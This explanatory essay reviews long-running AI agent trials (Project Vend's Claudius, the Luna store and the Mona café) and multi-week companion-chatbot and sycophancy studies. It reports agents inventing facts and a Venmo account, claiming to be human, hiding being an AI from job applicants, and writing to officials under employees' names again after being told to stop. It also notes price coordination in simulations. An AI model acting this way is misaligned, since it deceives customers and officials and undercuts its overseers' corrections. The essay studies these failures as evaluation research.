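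For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. A short test could have caught this, and a tester could have found within ten minutes that Claudius gave discounts too readily by asking for one.

The trial ran long enough to show that one correction did not last. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If the test had ended with the announcement, the correction would have looked successful.

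Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Researchers call the general problem sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes it less accurate or worse at its task. In a shop, the user is the customer and the task is to make a profit, so a concession that pleases the customer can harm the business.

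On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon home of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

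Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noted that the date was 1 April. It recorded a meeting in its notes, also invented, in which security said that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The set-up was misleading in places. For instance, the agent was told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. One episode in about a month gives little idea of how often to expect another. If such episodes occur at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every three years to five or six a month. The Vending-Bench simulation had given some warning of this kind of breakdown, because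 its runs included similar escalating emails to an authority, but the claim to be human was new.

### Phase two: a manager and a checklist

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In the second phase of the trial at Anthropic, Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London during this phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

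Claudius received new tools, including a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory now showed what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $10. Someone who tracked only discounts could have concluded that the manager was strict. Some of the extra refunds may reflect a growing business, because these figures are totals, not rates per sale.

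The two agents also used the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the manager was not an independent check on the shopkeeper. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other custom goods, many of which made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house. Anthropic thinks the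 clear division of work helped because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink, but the manager may have made things worse.

These conclusions rest on comparisons over time, and many things changed at once. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, and there was no clear boundary between the phases. Better prompts reduced the discounts, but employees had also begun to tire of asking for them. Fewer requests would raise profits even if the agent had not improved. A simulation with a fixed sales formula cannot reproduce this novelty effect among customers.

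Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop, partly because its own staff had become used to it. Researchers could find out how much the procedures helped by running simulations with and without them, using the same model and the same customers.

### Overnight conversations between agents

The manager, Seymour Cash, and the shopkeeper, Claudius, shared a Slack channel for discussing strategy. On some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had chatted all night. In one exchange, the agents claimed that the business had gone from $0 to $527 "+infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Seymour Cash declared "eternal transcendence", and Claudius replied with further congratulations and lists of supposed achievements.

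One plausible explanation is that each agent's reply became part of the text the other used to write its next one. If both tend to answer praise with slightly stronger praise, the language can escalate without anything happening in the shop. A customer's question would probably have interrupted the exchange, but no one was there at night.

Finding this rambling doesn't require real customers or a long field trial, because it appears within a day and two agents and an empty channel are easy to set up in a laboratory. A ten-minute test, however, might have shown only cheerful cooperation between the agents. Anthropic compares the rambling messages to a pattern it had already described in its system card for Claude 4, the report that accompanied the model's release. Firmer prompts eventually stopped most of them.

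### The San Francisco store

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the books, candles, games and other stock, set the opening hours and commissioned a mural.

Luna also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

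Within two weeks of opening, Luna had made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna still predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After 13 days it published its own account, *On Running a Real Business*, which reported growing revenue and a new book club but also noted that novelty brings people in only once.

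Despite its early growth, the store had still not made a profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a newspaper reporter who visited and found no customers. Revenue is almost certain to grow in the first days after a shop opens, so a two-week trial would have been a poor guide to the business. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* describes losses but satisfied employees.

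### The forgotten attendance policy

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). As the worker kept arriving late, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

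Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that the staff handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's working memory. Luna could still look up the rules in storage when the lab asked, but nothing had prompted it to do so earlier.

This weakness had already appeared in Vending-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them back. Luna would probably have passed a test about the policy on the day it wrote it.

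Lost memory may not be the whole explanation. Luna had evidently detected the lateness, since it issued warnings, and an agent with a strong tendency to please people might have hesitated even with the policy in view. The lab's request also both led Luna to find the rules and raised the question of whether the worker should stay. If Andon Labs had asked only for the rules, the result would have been better evidence about memory.

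Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing the start-up behind it. Publicity may affect which incidents the public hears about, though it doesn't make them untrue. Routine orders to suppliers won't make the news, so published anecdotes can't establish how often an agent makes mistakes.

### The café in Stockholm

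Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. According to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries.

Mona was less successful at ordering. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to the lab's description quoted in Willison (2026). It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Other orders included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too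 late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. They displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window. She said Mona completely forgot what it had bought once an old order dropped out of the window. This could explain why Mona would buy napkins again when the storeroom was full. It doesn't explain the eggs, since avoiding that mistake required knowing what equipment the kitchen had, or the canned tomatoes, which were a poor solution to a problem Mona had correctly identified. The order dates would help show whether Mona bought too many napkins because it forgot earlier orders or because it misjudged the quantity. Six orders of 1,000 over two months would suggest forgetting, while one order of 6,000 would suggest a mistake about quantity.

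Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after staff told it to stop, it did so again under a different colleague's name. As with Claudius's discounts, a test that ended with the correction would have missed the repeat. If the instruction had dropped out of Mona's context window, the lab could fix the problem by keeping the instruction there permanently, but the problem would be more serious if Mona still had the instruction and ignored it.

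Mona also misread the café's sales records, taking the lack of sales during closed hours for a lack of demand. Sales measure demand only when customers can buy. Suppose a café closes at three and its manager uses the till records to decide whether to stay open until five. The records show no sales after three, so the manager keeps the early closing time, and next month's records appear to confirm the decision. The manager could correct the mistake by opening late for a week, but not by collecting more records from the same hours.

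Vending-Bench produced a similar error, though it could not have produced this exact one because a vending machine has no closing time. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed poor sales to the machine's location and started looking for a new site, when sales were actually poor because it had failed to stock the machine.

### Why the café's change of model is a poor comparison

The café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so the early losses don't reflect the café's normal running costs.

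Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, the fees for the text Mona processed and produced matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Trade had clearly fallen. Even if the first $5,700 covers nearly four weeks, it amounts to over $200 a day, and ten purchases would have to average more than $20 each to match that.

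The model behind Mona also changed after the opening. Comparing the results before and after is not a reliable test of the two models, because several other things changed around the same time. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the opening, and some people came out of curiosity to see a café run by AI. A later model ran the café without much of that publicity, so it could look worse even if it was better.

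Other changes would favour the later model. It did not have to pay again for setting up the café, and it inherited any surplus stock. If an agent buys no napkins for three months, it may still have 5,000 left rather than have learned restraint. The baristas had also learned to watch for strange orders. If Andon Labs had replaced the first model with an exact copy of itself, sales would probably still have fallen as public interest faded, and spending would probably have fallen too.

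Alternating the models week by week would spread the effects of season and publicity more evenly, but each model would inherit the other's orders, notes and promises. A fair test would start both models with the same stock and records and give them the same customers, which a single café can't do. Comparing Mona with Luna wouldn't be a fair test either, because they run different kinds of business in different countries.

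### Which failures went away

The early collapses over late deliveries seem to have become much less of a problem. Vending-Bench 2 includes delayed and failed deliveries, yet by 2026 the leading models averaged thousands of dollars over the year, which would be difficult if they often gave up in the third week. At Anthropic's shop, Claudius sold below cost less often once it could always see what it had paid and had to check before quoting a price. Newer models may also have helped, but showing the purchase price addresses the cause directly.

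Lost records were still causing trouble more than a year after Project Vend began. Anthropic had named learning and memory as substantial challenges in phase one, and later agents in the store and café had similar difficulties. A larger context window would only delay the loss, since a business with a three-year lease will eventually fill any fixed window. Phase two suggests that software could address the problem more directly by requiring the agent to check the storeroom before every order and by displaying the attendance policy whenever a worker clocks in late. The agent would then not need to remember that the information exists.

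Invented facts also recurred. Claudius had made up a payment account and an employee, and Mona told a barista to expect a 150-person event that did not exist, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026). A later model and a larger operation had not eliminated such inventions, but the cases don't show whether they have become rarer, because the models and businesses were different.

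Claudius's willingness to please customers first showed in its discounts, but it was harder to remove than they were. In phase two, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted to name the manager agent "Big Dawg", as a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to step in and restore Seymour Cash as chief executive.

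Better performance in the simulation has raised a different concern, because a model that keeps its business running has more opportunity to fix prices than one that abandons its vending machine after 18 days. In August 2026, when Luna was struggling with its own attendance policy, Claude Opus 5 had already earned the highest balance in a simulation in which the competing models coordinated their prices. Luna ran on an earlier Claude model, so the store's failures are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would run it. A stronger model might keep better track of its rules and stock, but the simulations suggest that its owners would also need to check how it treats suppliers, competitors and customers who ask for refunds.

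## Companion chatbots used daily for weeks: effects on the user

At Anthropic's shop, Claudius's tendency to please its customers cost the business money. A companion chatbot, which people talk to for company or emotional support, is meant to please its user, so any harm would fall mainly on that user. Some chatbots, such as Replika, are sold for this purpose, but many people use general assistants like ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

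A single session can show whether someone enjoys talking to a chatbot, but not whether they will see friends less often two months later or become so emotionally dependent on it that stopping causes distress. Several teams have therefore asked people to chat with one every day for weeks and tracked their loneliness, attachment and well-being.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

The largest of these trials varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues used Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B and wanted to increase the strength of this behavior in small steps.

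A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers transforms before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs. If h is the activations and v is the vector, the later layers receive h + λv, where λ is the dose. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, while λ = 1 adds the vector once and λ = −1 subtracts it once.

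To find v, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair was written to build a relationship with the user through humour, expressions of feeling, claims of personal experience and interest in the user, while the other was formal and distant. The team then trained v so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.

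The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm because a user can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering grew stronger, with little loss of coherence.

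The vector also affected the model's sycophancy, which rose on a standard test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main trial used. People who preferred the warmer versions may have liked the model's agreement as much as its warmth.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses between −1 and 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or debated British policy, and whether the model had a memory of their earlier chats. Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday.

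In the first session, people rated the warm models (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this narrowing came from the cold models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points over the month. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold models at any stage, so the novelty effect was limited to the models' appeal.

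Engagement and attachment peaked when the model's warmth was set to λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. People in the earlier study had perceived warmth as rising linearly with λ, and the replies remained coherent, so the decline probably reflects how people react to a very warm model. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot may seem friendly when it makes a joke but false when it reminisces about its childhood.

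The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its approximate position still matters because the researchers placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28 on the same scale, and models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023.

Memory made no detectable difference to how much people liked the model, although they readily noticed whether it remembered them. The model's appeal faded either way, so the decline seems to come from changes in the users.

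### How liking and wanting came apart

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep opening an app long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how strongly participants agreed that they felt sad because the week's conversations were over.

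Separation distress was on average 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster at higher doses. Participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster at higher doses too. Those with a warm model thus came to enjoy it a little less but minded losing it more. At the end of the month, they rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than participants with a cold model did.

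The evidence that warmth increases wanting is stronger than the evidence that wanting grows with time. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week. When the conversations ended in the second week, participants faced a break until Monday, but in the fourth they were losing the model for good, along with a paid task. Everyone earned the same wage, so money can't explain the gap between warm and cold models, but it could have contributed to the rise seen with both. The faster growth at higher doses was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

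The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment that took participants some effort. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. Of those who reached this point, 44% said goodbye. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but they also often did so to the coldest one, so the average goodbye rate did not differ between warm and cold models.

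When the researchers sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, 23% showed falling liking and rising wanting, a pattern they associate with dependence. Discussing emotional topics with a warm model, rather than politics with a cold one, produced one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people. But the sorting ignores the size of the changes, so it groups someone whose liking fell by half a point with someone who is thoroughly bored and can't stop. The pattern may be an early warning sign, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

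### What a single session would have shown

A short evaluation would have put the warm models' advantage at 11 points, almost three times the 4 points that lasted. This comparison is strong because both figures come from the same trial, which assigned doses at random. For other outcomes, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the model in one session and, about a month later, answered further questions. The table compares warm models with cold ones. Its single-session results come from this second trial, except in the engagement row.

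| Outcome | Single session | Four weeks of daily use |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +11 points | +4 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +1.3 points (not significant) | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

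The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. A developer who relied on one session would have concluded that people prefer a warm model and that it has no lasting influence on what they want or believe.

The comparison between the two trials has weaknesses. Participants came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to one session or twenty. People willing to commit to a month of conversations may already like chatbots more than others do. Also, about 9% of those who started the month dropped out.

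The timing also differed. The month-long group answered the final questions right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered the questions about companionship and consciousness about a month after theirs, when any effect of the session might have worn off. To find out whether the effects of daily use wear off, the researchers would have had to question the month-long group again a few weeks later.

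The difference between the two effects on future companionship (5.8 versus 1.3 points) is also uncertain. Judging from the published figures, it is only about twice its standard error, so chance could account for a good part of it.

A short evaluation would have given much the same answer on well-being as the long trial. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and the researchers combined the results into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically differ), so an average benefit or harm of even a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Warm models improved people's mood more right after a conversation, by 2.5 points,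 but this advantage shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect that appeared only with repeated use. People who talked about emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the people who talked about emotional topics had not become worse, whereas the policy debaters had improved by 0.09. The paper's interval for that improvement, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something that did them more good. This interpretation relies on the comparison between groups that the researchers did not randomise.

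### Replika against word games

A trial that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one can't show whether people would be better off doing something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded timestamped screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished were almost evenly split between the groups.

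Loneliness, social health and the effect people thought their daily task was having on their relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. But the trial could have missed a modest effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The finding is compatible with a benefit or harm several times larger than the effects Kirk and colleagues could rule out for warmth.

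On days 7 and 14, people in the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players, at about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. A two-week trial would have reported a difference that the day-21 results did not support.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. But how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. The researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike, so people with a positive attitude to AI might have rated Replika as both more humanlike and better for their social lives.

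Guingrich and Graziano also checked what people did without pay. Four weeks after the trial, they surveyed 65 people from each group. Forty had kept playing the word games after the trial, while 14 had kept using Replika. By this measure, the chatbot was less habit-forming than word games such as Wordle, though popular games like these are quite habit-forming themselves. Six of the 65 were still using Replika at the time of the survey, and we can learn little about people like them from a group average.

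### Attachment without a matching rise in dependence

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues studied general assistants instead of a dedicated companion. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about subjects such as relationships, stress and health. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Guingrich and Graziano describe assignment to the two groups as random, but Chandra and colleagues mainly describe balancing the groups for gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions.

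Attachment to the AI rose by 61% among the active users and by 28% in the comparison group, who only answered weekly questions about AI. The difference of 33 percentage points has a 95% interval from 2 to 64, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 61% to emotional conversations. The percentages also make the change look larger than it was, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% rise. At the end, only 40% of the active users agreed that they felt attached.

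Some participants had strong feelings about parting with the chatbot. One, who had confided in ChatGPT during a bad fight with a partner, wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

Dependence, by contrast, changed by almost the same amount in both groups. The researchers asked about excessive use, loss of control, withdrawal and similar problems. Withdrawal symptoms, for example, rose by 18% among the active users and 16% in the comparison group. At the end, a third of the active users said AI was a primary source of mental health support for them, compared with 8% of the others. But the active users had been told to use AI that way every day, so their answers may reflect that instruction.

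About a quarter of the participants in Chandra and colleagues' trial dropped out, partly because the researchers paid for each stage separately rather than holding back a large bonus for the end. Dropout on this scale can make a trend appear where there is none. Suppose attachment rises by one point in 50 people and falls by one point in another 50, so the average change is zero. If 25 of those whose attachment is falling get bored and leave, the remaining 75 show an average rise of a third of a point. The researchers kept the groups balanced for background characteristics, but that does not show whether the people who left had been losing interest.

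### ChatGPT for four weeks, and the trouble with heavy use

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a four-week trial with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, according to Guingrich and Graziano's summary. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

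Across the groups, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have had another cause, such as the season or people's tendency to give milder answers when they repeat a questionnaire. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of voice with text, but not of four weeks of ChatGPT with four weeks without it.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06 in either direction. They are also correlational, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. Someone whose flatmate has just moved out might talk to ChatGPT for 40 minutes a night because the flat is empty, and would appear in the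 data as a heavy user who became lonelier.

To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, for example by allowing some ten minutes a day and others an hour. Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the model was but kept everyone's conversations short, so their study did not test the effect of spending more time with it.

### Relief after a conversation and loneliness after two weeks

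The best evidence of benefit comes from asking people how they feel immediately after a chat. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after each day's conversation with a chatbot. The average rating was 36.6 before the conversation and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because people experienced the daily check-ins as care, so the drop within each session is better evidence of relief than the decline over the week.

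A later trial tested whether such relief accumulates with daily use. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the university's researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a fellow first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

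In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), students were in a less negative mood after talking to a chatbot called Sam than after writing in a journal. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and the chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had. The team registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most flattering outcome afterwards.

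Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li suggests that texting the chatbot may have lacked the chance to care for someone else. A simpler possible explanation is that two new students at the same university might arrange to meet. UBC quotes the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, as saying that the result may not apply to more isolated people, such as elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone.

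A session-by-session evaluation of Sam would have correctly shown that mood improved, but it could not have measured the students' loneliness after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues also found better mood after conversations but no lasting benefit. Neither trial tested a chatbot built for therapy, which might do better.

### Where the trials agree and conflict

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or well-being | Attachment or continued use |
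|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No effect of warmth | Warmth raised attachment and future intentions |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Slightly less lonely across groups | Heavier users reported more dependence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference | Fewer continued than with word games |
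| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Usual internet and AI use | No clear difference in how much people liked company | Attachment rose more, dependence did not |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Texting a student or keeping a journal | No better than a journal | Fewer continued than with texting a student |

None of the trials found a large average effect on loneliness or well-being in either direction. Their findings conflict more on whether people get hooked. Participants who had a warm model in Britain said they were more likely to seek AI companionship, while most of the Replika users stopped using it when the payments ended. Both results can hold because the trials made different comparisons. British participants used a warm or a cold model and reported their intentions, whereas those in the Replika trial used a chatbot or a game and reported their behaviour. A warm model may increase the desire for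 AI company without making it as appealing as a game. Some people who say they will seek AI companionship may never do so.

The trials also defined attachment differently. Missing a chatbot, feeling attached to it and being unable to cut down are different experiences, and only the last is clearly a problem. Chandra and colleagues measured both attachment and dependence, and found that over five weeks one could rise without a matching rise in the other.

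### People who choose a companion

In all five trials, researchers told people to chat. People who seek out a companion themselves may react differently from those who open one to earn a bonus. Guingrich and Graziano summarise two earlier studies that suggest this. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and the participants felt less drawn to it and disclosed less over time. Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 people who were already using Replika, and their relationships with it gradually deepened. The two studies also involved different chatbots, so choice may not explain all of the difference.

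In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already had AI companions and asked them to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants perceived the chatbot differently from their own companions, but by the third week they saw the two more similarly. A single laboratory session would have shown only the initial difference. The study had no group of people without companions, and about a quarter of participants dropped out, perhaps including those who never warmed to the new chatbot.

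Surveys of voluntary chatbot use are less reassuring than the trials. Folk and Dunn (2026) questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, and people who reported more chatbot use also tended to be lonelier, according to 404 Media. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. These findings cover the use that matters most, but the direction of cause is unclear. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Researchers could separate these possibilities by recruiting existing users and asking a random half to stop for a month, with support for anyone who found this distressing.

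Averages from ordinary volunteers are also a poor measure of rare, severe harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and people used it only for technical problems. If participants would have reported every serious case, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at about 1 in 665 for the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation. At a rate just below that bound, about 150,000 of every 100 million companion chatbot users would be seriously harmed.

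## Long personal conversations: changes in the model's behaviour

In the companion trials, researchers mostly measured how users changed over several weeks. The chatbot's answers can also change over that time, even if the model stays the same. Developers also update their models, and a user may be unable to tell whether a new tone comes from an update or from the conversation.

### What enters the model's input

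A language model's parameters, the numbers set by its training, normally stay the same while people use it, but its input changes. With each new message, the chat software usually sends the model the conversation so far, and may add memories saved from earlier conversations and a short profile of the user. The model generates its reply from all of this text.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to skip her sister's birthday dinner. If this is her first message, the model has only the question to work from, and it may tell her that she owes her sister an apology. After two months of daily use, its input may also include her complaints about her sister and forty earlier replies that took her side. The same model might then praise her for setting a boundary. A test that starts from an empty conversation would show only the advice to apologize.

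*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, while some recent models accept more than a million tokens. A larger context window delays the kind of forgetting seen in the store and café agents, but it also lets old conversations influence new answers for longer.

### Two weeks of real conversations

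Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested this with real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation, sending an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models new questions with and without these histories.

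Ten questions were requests for personal advice, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, forum members had decided that the poster behaved badly. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority judgment of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

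The models answered with no history, with a student's full transcript, or with a memory profile distilled from that transcript.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | Change with transcript | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
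| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

The profile had a much larger effect than the transcript in three of the models, although it contained less information. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Testing the instruction with an empty profile would have helped to separate its effect from that of the facts.

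Some of the transcript's effect may come from its length. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with equally long, unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish when given 38% of the real transcripts, and the researchers had to leave those out.

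As the researchers' regression equation is written, each published increase describes only the eight students who were neither men nor liberals, because the equation lets the effect of a history differ by gender and politics. The researchers found no significant differences between groups, but a study of this size could easily miss one.

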